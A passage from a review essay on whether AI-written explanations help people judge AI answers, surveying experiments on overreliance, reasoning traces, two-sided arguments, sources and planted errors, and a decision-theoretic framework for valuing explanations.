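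By this account, explanations failed in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because the reviews were easy to judge without them and the LSAT explanations were too complicated to check. Both claims are plausible, but they show how flexible the account is. Almost any failure could mean that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard, unless someone separately measures the effort of doing the task unaided and the effort of checking the explanation, as the last maze experiment did.

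The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because a path through a wall proves that something is wrong. In the Rome example, the chatbot supported a wrong answer with two true facts, so checking those facts, however easy, would not have exposed the error.

### Explanations that settle the question

That difference is central to *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, argue that an explanation helps people decide better than either they or the AI could alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, and readers can rarely tell from that whether the answer is right.

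They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard mathematical puzzle, which may take very long to find but is quick to check. The benefit can be large even if the AI is poor. If a person can tell for certain when the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem alone with accuracy *h*, then:

- Accuracy together = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that picks the correct category for an image, out of 1,000, only 10% of the time. With its help, someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%, although ordinary advice from such a weak AI would be useless.

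The same format of explanation can allow verification in one case and not in another. Suppose an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The highlight is accurate, but the review may end by calling the film terrible, and the reader has to read all of it to find out. Verification can also depend on the question. A highlighted path through a maze proves that there is a way out, but not that the path is the shortest one. To verify that, the reader would need to see the shortest path to every exit.

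Fok and Weld concede that an explanation can sometimes expose an error without proving the right answer, for example if an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They expect this to help only rarely. The AI may be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, or right for a bad reason. In the second case the reader may reject a correct answer, and at best has to redo the whole task. For some questions, such as whether a particular defendant will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer in advance.

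On this view, faithfulness matters little, at least for a single decision. If an AI guesses an answer and then writes a proof of it, the proof is unfaithful to how the AI reached the answer, but it still shows that the answer is right.

As evidence, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow verification and there was no complementary performance (people and AI together doing better than either alone). Three more, including those of Bansal and colleagues, showed complementary performance, but they also showed it without explanations. In the remaining five, the explanations allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance.

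Such a clean division calls for some caution. The researchers already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results themselves are open to dispute. One of the five successes is a trivia experiment that appears to be the same one Bansal and colleagues had listed as showing no complementary performance. In two others, people questioned an AI interactively, so something besides the explanation may also have helped them.

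The two accounts agree about mazes but differ on what else would help. If overreliance comes from saving effort, higher stakes should reduce it whenever people can do the task. If the problem is that the explanation contains nothing to verify, even a highly motivated reader who studies it carefully will not know whether to believe the answer.

Fok and Weld also question whether overreliance is always a fault. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, always accepting the AI's advice is the best available strategy, yet it gives the person an overreliance rate of 100%. Fok and Weld suggest judging reliance by whether the person could expect the AI to do better, given what the person knew at the time. Judging each decision by how it turned out penalises people for mistakes they could not have foreseen.

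### Reasoning in words and reasoning in pictures

A later study with LSAT questions got a much better result using newer explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 university students, in groups of 20, each answered ten difficult questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model. Another 100 students worked on visual puzzles, finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from 2025, wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and a specialised image model provided the probabilities. In both tasks the researchers chose items so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Participants could see the full question or puzzle, so they could check the advice.

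| Task and support | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, with ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT, with an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT, with the AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Puzzles, with Claude's explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
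| Puzzles, with the AI's probabilities | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |

On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5's explanations were better on every measure, and only the students who saw them scored higher (72.5%) than the AI itself (60%). This was probably complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either would alone. The study had no group working without AI to confirm this, but students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, so students working alone are unlikely to have reached 72.5%.

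The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had cut them to at most two sentences. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have shown more of the argument, which would make them easier to check against the question. The experiment did not test this, and its questions and participants also differed from those in the earlier experiment.

The last column of the table counts a wrong answer as corrected only if the student rejected it and also found the right option. Some students may have rejected the wrong answer without finding the right one, so overreliance with ChatGPT-5's explanations could have been anything up to 52.5%. The published rates do not show whether it was lower than without them. The paper also gives the same test statistic for correction rates as for accuracy, probably through a copying error, so it is unclear whether the difference in correction rates is significant.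 The difference in accuracy is large and does not depend on this.

The visual puzzles gave a different result. Students scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help, but no form of help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. In a separate experiment, 27 students solved puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was about the same (48.8%) after they saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

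An April 2026 version of the paper claimed a "persuasion paradox", based on the difference in error recovery between 16.2% and 37.5% in the table, or 13 and 30 corrected answers out of 80. In the August revision, the test across all forms of AI help for these puzzles gives *p* = .055, just short of significance, and the paper concludes more cautiously that the best form of help depends on the task. Explanations may well have hidden the AI's errors from people in the visual puzzles, but this experiment, with 20 people per group, is inconclusive.

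Both accounts of when explanations work are consistent with the contrast. Readers can fairly easily follow and test a verbal explanation of a verbal argument, but they have to match a verbal description of a visual pattern to the shapes one by one. This remains a guess, because the tasks also used different models, whose explanations may have differed in quality.

A simple rule would have produced the best result on the puzzles, 69.5%. It used the AI's top answer when the AI gave that answer a much higher probability than the next one, and the student's answer otherwise. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the responses of students who had seen the probabilities, and did not test the rule on a new group.

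### More persuasive explanations

If explanations work partly by persuading, stronger persuasion might increase reliance further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, with 320 people and GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Participants saw a short profile and predicted either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. GPT-4o was right on roughly 67% to 76% of the profiles. People saw its prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. They could compare the explanation with the profile, but the profile was not enough to determine the answer. After each decision, they found out whether they had been right.

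Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Reliance differed, but it did not rise steadily as the explanations became more persuasive, as the researchers had predicted it would. Only the neutral explanation made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone. The effect of the persuasive version was marginal, and reliance fell with the extreme one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

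People followed both right and wrong predictions more often, which helps explain why accuracy hardly changed. If an AI is right 70% of the time, accepting both its right and wrong answers five percentage points more often raises accuracy by only two points, which is probably too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The extremely persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, even though the timer started only after the full explanation appeared.

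### Averages over many experiments

The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on the task, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of many. They found 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The papers reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each of which is a single comparison; one experiment can produce several.

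The meta-analysis uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

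One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own score. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, it would be hard for explanations to help on the tasks where people most need help.

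Results did not differ significantly between experiments in which the AI gave an explanation and those in which it didn't. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give, because the two groups of experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The results varied a great deal, and an average could hide explanations that helped in some tasks and did harm in others.

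*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. It covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes as of October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (*p* = .002). That finding is exploratory and comes from comparing different experiments, so the explanations may not have caused the larger improvements.

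Even if they did, people may have gained simply by accepting more answers from AI systems that were more accurate than they were. Comparing them with the AI alone would show whether they added anything of their own, but only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that allow this comparison.

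## Exam problems with reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues reported an experiment on the kinds of explanation that chatbots now show, including raw reasoning traces. They wanted to know how explanations affect readers who have only the AI's text to go on, unlike most participants in the experiments on decision aids.

The problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. One was to find the integral of *x*² cos *x* ÷ (1 + *e*ˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The 125 participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems themselves.

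Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1 (2025). Four of the problems were the same for everyone and the other four varied. Participants first said whether they could solve the problem, then read R1's answer and judged whether it was correct. Each correct judgement earned them 25 cents. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

- **Answer only.**
- **Reasoning trace:** everything R1 wrote before answering, including its double-checking.
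- **Summary:** a version of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini (2024). The leading companies show users something like this instead of the raw trace.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was correct. DeepSeek V3 (2024) wrote it afterwards and had instructions to defend the answer whether or not it was right.
- **Two-sided explanation:** reasons why the answer might be right, followed by reasons why it might be wrong, also from DeepSeek V3.

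R1 solved the integral correctly, as π²/4 − 2. In the two-sided explanation, the reasons in favour worked through the solution. The reasons against were mostly slips someone could make, such as a sign error that would turn −2 into +2, and none identified an actual mistake. A reader could take that as a sign that the answer was right, but only if wrong answers tended to get more specific objections.

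### Which answers readers accepted

The first three columns below are published figures. The last two follow from them by the formulas for *d′* and *c*.

| | Right answers accepted (*H*) | Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | False trust | Discrimination (*d′*) | Acceptance bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
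| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper's table does not support its abstract, which says that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the table, discrimination was higher with every type of explanation than with the answer alone, and it was highest with the trace. False trust was lower with every type, although Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. People also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the summary and, by a fraction of a point, with the trace, although the paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that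 had this effect.

Palod and colleagues based their conclusion on how many wrong answers people accepted with the trace (54%) and with the one-sided explanation (58%). But people who saw no explanation also accepted 54%. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. In the signal detection picture, the trace moved the two curves apart and lowered the threshold, and these effects cancelled out for wrong answers. The two-sided explanation moved the curves about as far apart without lowering the threshold.

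Whether the reasoning trace or the two-sided explanation is better depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, readers of either were right about 60% of the time. If R1 had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have been right 69% of the time with the trace and 65% with the two-sided explanation. With an AI that was usually wrong, readers would have been right more often with the two-sided explanation.

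### How much could be chance

Even the more favourable reading, that every explanation helped, is uncertain, because each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements. For example, people accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers with no explanation and 45 of 96 with the two-sided explanation.

With so few judgements, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points for a difference between two acceptance rates and about 0.5 for a difference between two values of *d′*. The trace gave the largest improvement in *d′* over the answer alone, 0.42, which is within that margin. Combining all four types of explanation gives a *d′* of 0.48, which is 0.32 higher than with the answer alone. The margin of error for that difference is 0.40, so it could still be due to chance. The trace and the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by slightly more than the margin of error,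 but neither increase would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The real uncertainty is larger, because these margins treat every judgement as independent. Each person made eight judgements, and half of all judgements concerned the same four problems. One unusually convincing wrong answer among those four could have changed the results noticeably. The paper's results section reports no significance tests. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer either the trace or the two-sided explanation.

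Some participants also said that they knew the answer to a problem immediately. They judged 80% of R1's answers correctly without any explanation, so they could evidently check them. The people who said they could not solve the problem are a better test of what explanations do for readers who can't check:

| Type of explanation | Accuracy of people who could not solve the problem |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 46.7% |
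| One-sided explanation | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 56.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 57.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 58.9% |

These figures come from even fewer judgements, so they are weak evidence. The two-sided explanation had no advantage over the trace or its summary among the readers who most needed help.

### Explanations that readers found helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces. R1 wrote the trace before giving its answer, whereas a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards. The trace may still not be faithful to R1's reasoning. Someone choosing by these ratings would have picked the one-sided explanation, although *d′* was higher with the trace and the two-sided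 explanation.

The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many answers people accepted when they did and did not find the explanation helpful.

| | Helpful: right answers accepted | Helpful: wrong answers accepted | Not helpful: right answers accepted | Not helpful: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
| Summary of the trace | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
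| One-sided explanation | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, and only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they did not, 67% were correct. The pattern was reversed for the two-sided explanation, where 64% of judgements were correct when people found it helpful and 51% when they did not.

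Palod and colleagues conclude that the more convincing an explanation is, the worse people become at noticing errors. The order of the questions makes this hard to establish. Participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, and someone who has just decided that R1 is wrong may be reluctant to call its reasoning helpful. The judgement could therefore have influenced the rating. Some of the groups are also small, with only 34 one-sided explanations rated "not helpful", for example.

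Preference was also a poor guide in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). Fifty people read reasoning from GPT-5, a 2025 model, in six formats. The questions involved arithmetic, facts or logic, and participants could see the full question, so they had some means of checking the reasoning. The researchers planted a single error in each of 42 pieces of reasoning to measure how well people found mistakes. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also raised more false alarms about correct reasoning in the formats they preferred.

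### Arguments for and against a claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already tested two-sided explanations in fact-checking. In the study, 80 people each judged 20 claims that others had written to deceive. The AI was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, far weaker than today's models, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

The study compared five groups of 16 people. The first had no help, and the second had ten Wikipedia passages. The third read GPT-3.5's verdict on the claim with a one-sided explanation, and the fourth read GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim side by side, with no overall verdict. The fifth had both the passages and the one-sided explanation. Only the second and fifth groups had an outside source to check the claims against, and only the fifth could also use it to check what GPT-3.5 wrote.

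| | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

In the last two columns, a reader counts as accepting the AI's verdict whenever the reader's answer matched it, even in groups that did not see the verdict.

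The paired arguments reduced overreliance, as Si and colleagues concluded. Agreement with wrong verdicts fell from 65% with the one-sided explanation to 44%. But agreement with right verdicts also fell, from 87% to 73%, and *d′* stayed almost the same, so people became less inclined to agree with the AI without getting better at recognising when it was right.

The exam experiment may have had a similar result. Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided one removed most of the extra acceptance bias but raised *d′* by only 0.10. Based on the figures from the fact-checking experiment, two-sided arguments lead to better decisions than a one-sided explanation only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time, and for the exam problems this threshold is about 64%. Two-sided explanations therefore looked good with R1 partly because Palod and colleagues chose its answers so that half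 were wrong.

Participants' most common way of using the paired arguments, described in about 42% of comments, was to choose the side with the stronger case. This could easily mislead them. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre had the third most wins of any baseball manager. GPT-3.5 wrote that he ranked third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it, and readers could not tell from the texts which number was true.

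In another 27% of comments, people noticed that both arguments supported the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, which revealed the right answer. A more capable model might argue for the wrong side well enough to remove this clue.

The passages took 2.5 minutes per claim to read, compared with one minute for the explanation. Discrimination was highest when people read the passages, with or without the explanation, but these differences are uncertain because each group had 16 people.

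### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links to sources in a larger experiment. The 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and half were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search the web themselves.

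| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative *d′* means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people had gotten wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

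Explanations mainly made people readier to accept answers. Sources raised *d′* by about 0.5, which is unlikely to be chance because each percentage is based on 308 judgements. With both, people told correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as with sources alone, but they were again readier to accept answers.

Participants who had links used them in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but did not open them. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might only make wrong answers look more credible.

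Explanations that contradicted themselves were less persuasive. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so something else about those three questions could have made people suspicious. But Si and colleagues also found that when readers correctly rejected the verdict of a one-sided explanation, the most common reason they gave was that the explanation had contradicted itself.

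A contradiction is one of the few faults that readers can find without outside knowledge. This might help explain why people discriminated fairly well with R1's long traces, which contain more steps that could conflict with one another, but nobody has tested this explanation.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the evidence was on the same screen as the AI's answer, and people read far more of it. The 208 participants each saw eight claims with predictions from Qwen2.5-14B, a small 2024 model. Half of the predictions were wrong. Participants could open two documents about each claim, then chose whether to use the prediction or do more research.

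| | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Neither type of explanation significantly changed how often people used the predictions, and *d′* was about 1.0 in all three conditions. But the explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when the evidence is close at hand and the explanation refers to it.

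The experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because everyone had access to it. The *d′* values also aren't directly comparable with those from the other experiments. Someone who thinks a prediction is probably right may still ask for more research, which is a safer choice than calling the prediction wrong.

### Planted errors and a confident tone

People may also check reasoning less carefully when it sounds confident. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people. Each person saw one picture with a short description and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour shown was morally acceptable. GPT-4V, a 2023 model, wrote the original reasoning. The researchers then left it unchanged, removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They also varied the wording from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to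 confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants could check the reasoning against the picture and description.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16% |
| Missing step | 39% |
| Invented detail | 66% |
| Contradiction | 69% |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice, probably because there was nothing on the page to object to. They were also the most common fault the researchers found in reasoning written by six other models without any planted errors.

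People reported an error in 50% of cases with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these averages appear to include sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning, since they are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw. They would also fall if a confident tone made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, so they don't show whether people became worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Tone had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the AI.

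The verdict made a larger difference than tone. When it matched the dataset's label, people reported errors in 4% of clean reasoning and 31% to 55% of flawed reasoning, depending on the flaw. When it contradicted the label, they reported errors in 27% of clean reasoning and 48% to 82% of flawed reasoning. People seem to have looked harder for faults, or been quicker to report them, when they disliked the conclusion. Some of the extra reports about "clean" reasoning may have been fair, because an argument that reaches the wrong verdict presumably contains a mistake. Readers of the exam problems would seldom have been warned by the conclusion in this way, since few could have had any intuition about whether an integral should equal π²/4 − 2.

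## Calculating what an explanation could be worth

When explanations barely improve people's decisions, the explanations may be poor, people may be using them badly, or the task may leave little room for improvement. An experiment on people cannot separate these possibilities on its own. Guo and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) therefore calculate how well an ideal reader could do the same task and compare people's actual performance with that.

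### The ideal reader

The method comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Its main example is a physician deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy. The decision has five parts:

- **State** *s*: the unknown fact that matters. It is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not.
- **Action** *a*: a biopsy (1) or no biopsy (0).
- **Payoff** *u*(*a*, *s*): the score for each combination. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. No biopsy always scores ε, a number between 0 and 1.
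- **Signal**: what the physician sees before choosing, such as an X-ray, an AI's prediction and an explanation.
- **Prior**: the probability of disease before the physician sees any signal.

The expected payoff of a biopsy equals the probability of disease, so a biopsy is worth doing only if that probability is above ε.

The ideal reader updates the prior by Bayes' rule and always chooses the action with the best expected payoff. She also knows exactly how often each signal occurs with and without the disease, which no real physician does. Three quantities follow:

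- Baseline *R*₀ = her average payoff if she sees no signal and must treat all patients alike
- Benchmark *R*(signal) = her average payoff if she chooses after seeing the signal
- Value of information = *R*(signal) − *R*₀

Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease and ε is 0.5. Giving everyone a biopsy scores 0.40 on average and giving nobody one scores 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50. Now suppose an X-ray shows a shadow in 30 of the 40 patients with the disease and 10 of the 60 without it. The chance of disease is 30 ÷ 40 = 75% for patients with a shadow and 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 17% for those without one. The ideal reader orders biopsies only for patients with a shadow and scores (30 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 60 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.60, so the X-ray is worth 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

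Guo and colleagues did the same calculation with hospital records and chest X-rays, also with ε at 0.5. The possible gain was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline, which they took as a sign that explanations could help with this task. The percentage means little, though, because adding 1 to every payoff would cut it to about 8% without changing the best decisions or the gain. The example is also partly artificial, because the researchers inferred "disease", meaning heart dysfunction, from two blood tests and chose the payoff of 0.5 for demonstration.

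### Why the ideal reader needs no explanation

Suppose an AI uses each patient's X-ray to predict their risk, and a program then outlines the part of the image that most influenced the prediction. The outline adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the X-ray and the prediction.

We can see why by sorting the patients into piles, so that everyone in a pile has the same X-ray and the same prediction. The program computes the outline from those two things alone, so everyone in a pile also has the same outline. Knowing the outline therefore doesn't divide any pile further, and the share of patients with the disease in each pile, the best action and the score all stay the same. If the program involved some randomness, the outline might split a pile at random, but each part would have the same expected share of patients with the disease.

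In symbols, *R*(input, prediction, explanation) = *R*(input, prediction). Economists use the term "garbling" for a signal computed from another signal, perhaps with added noise. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that a garbling is never worth more than the original signal, whatever the decision. By the same argument, the AI's prediction is redundant for an ideal reader who has everything the AI used. If such explanations help people, it is because people are not ideal readers.

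An ideal reader without the X-ray could learn something from the explanation. Guo and colleagues estimated how much four types of explanation would be worth on their own in the medical example. Showing a similar past patient was worth more than showing importance scores from SHAP or a related method called LIME, but every type was worth far less than the full input. A high value would not prove that an explanation contains reasons because, as *RORA* (2024) points out, a rationale can score very well on a measure of information just by restating the answer.

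### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values, which researchers should calculate in order:

- Theoretical value = *R*(input) − *R*₀
- Human-complementary value = *R*(human decisions, input) − *R*(human decisions)
- Behavioural value = people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

The first formula doesn't contain the explanation, because an explanation of this kind can at most help someone make full use of the input. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* describes this upper limit as a property of the task. If the theoretical value is small, no explanation method will look good on that task.

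The second value is what the input could still add for an ideal reader who already knows what people decided. The third is the causal effect of showing people the explanation.

We can extend the X-ray example to cover all three. Suppose physicians see the X-ray and the AI's prediction, but order biopsies for only half of the patients with a shadow, because they overlook the other shadows or doubt the AI. When they also see the outline, they order biopsies for four fifths of those with a shadow.

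| | Biopsies | Patients with the disease among them | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, no biopsies | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Physicians without the outline | 20 | 15 | 0.55 |
| Physicians with the outline | 32 | 24 | 0.58 |
| Ideal reader with the X-ray | 40 | 30 | 0.60 |

The theoretical value is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. An ideal reader who knew only the physicians' decisions would follow them and score 0.55, so the human-complementary value is 0.05. The behavioural value is 0.03, so the outline produced 60% of the improvement still available. A researcher who had measured only the behavioural value could not tell whether 0.03 was large or small.

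The behavioural value can be negative. If the outline also led physicians to order biopsies for 12 patients without a shadow, two of whom had the disease, the average payoff would fall to 0.54. The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretical value. Physicians who gave everyone a biopsy would have an average payoff of 0.40, so an explanation that led them to use the X-ray perfectly would have a behavioural value of 0.20.

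### From actions to beliefs

To study beliefs with the same method, the experimenter asks the reader for a probability and pays her as if she had acted on it. When ε is 0.5, stating 50% or more counts as choosing the biopsy. This is a proper scoring rule, because her honest answer already selects the best action for her belief, so she can't expect to earn more by misstating it. Any payoff can be converted into a proper scoring rule this way.

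However, the converted rule gives the same score for 60% as for 90%, so the reader in the Rome example, who became much surer of a wrong answer, would lose no points. The Brier score does reflect such changes, so it is a better choice when the strength of the belief matters as well as the decision.

Hullman suggests measuring both beliefs and actions. If people's beliefs improve but their decisions don't, they understood the explanation but failed to apply it. She also criticises experiments in which researchers give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. For example, a participant who thinks missing a disease is the worst mistake will order many biopsies and look careless to a researcher who counts only correct decisions.

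### Limited time and limited knowledge

Real readers often can't work out what the information in front of them implies. Suppose someone has ten seconds to decide whether 8,051 is prime, and an AI explains that it is 83 × 97. The factors follow from the number itself, so an ideal reader learns nothing, but a person in a hurry learns the answer and can check it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise by measuring information relative to what a particular observer can compute. On that measure, computation can create information, whereas in standard information theory, processing a signal can never add any.

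Other readers may hold accurate beliefs but choose carelessly. Guo and colleagues describe one such reader, who uses the explanation to estimate whether the AI is right. She compares the features the AI relied on with those she thinks should matter, and follows the prediction if they match. This works only to the extent that her ideas are sound. If she shares the chatbot's assumption in the Rome example, its explanation will match her ideas and make her surer of the wrong answer.

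A reader who knows nothing relevant can't make the comparison, so she could benefit only from an explanation that directly contains information about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Guo and colleagues are more open than Fok and Weld to explanations that don't let people verify the answer, provided the reader's understanding roughly matches reality. Their disagreement is partly about how often it does, which the theory can't settle.

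Many people, then, cannot reach the ideal reader's score. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a less capable reader instead. It scores explanations of how to navigate a map by simulating how a listener with partial information would act on them. These scores were related to how helpful people found the explanations.

### Explanations that bring new facts

A heatmap only rearranges what is already in the input and the prediction. A language model can also add facts it learned in training that are not in the user's question, such as the temperature in New York in January.

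Strictly, the proof could still apply. The model's training is over, so its text depends only on the question and the answer, apart from some randomness. But the proof also assumes a reader who knows how every question relates to its true answer. She would know that Rome lies further north before the chatbot replied, so the explanation would teach her nothing, and we can't infer from her case how much it would be worth to anyone else.

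A more useful comparison is with someone who reasons perfectly but lacks the facts. For her, the explanation is a new signal, and the proof no longer applies. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tell Me Why* that even perfect reasoners benefit from one another's explanations when their sources overlap. For example, two doctors might start from a 50% chance of disease and each arrive at 70%. If they looked at the same X-ray, the combined evidence still supports 70%. If they relied on independent tests, it supports about 84%. Hearing each other's explanations can tell them which case applies, which they couldn't learn from the probabilities alone.

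*REV* (2022) proposes scoring a rationale by how much new information it adds in support of an answer, beyond restating the question and answer. A rationale could score well by adding new facts that support a wrong answer, as the cold winters do.

For a perfect reasoner who can't check the facts, the value of an explanation depends on whether the AI writes differently when it is wrong. If its explanations contradict themselves more often when the answer is wrong, she can treat a contradiction as evidence of error. If the AI defends right and wrong answers equally well, as DeepSeek V3 was told to do in the exam experiment, she should ignore the explanation and rely on the AI's track record. Real readers seldom know which is the case, so text that she would ignore may persuade them.

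### Estimating the values from data

To estimate the benchmark, researchers need past cases in which they know the true state. If there are only a few possible signals, they can count how often each one occurs with each state. X-rays are harder because no two are the same. If every image appears only once in the data, an ideal reader who knows the data can look up the state for each one and score perfectly, even if X-rays are useless for predicting it.

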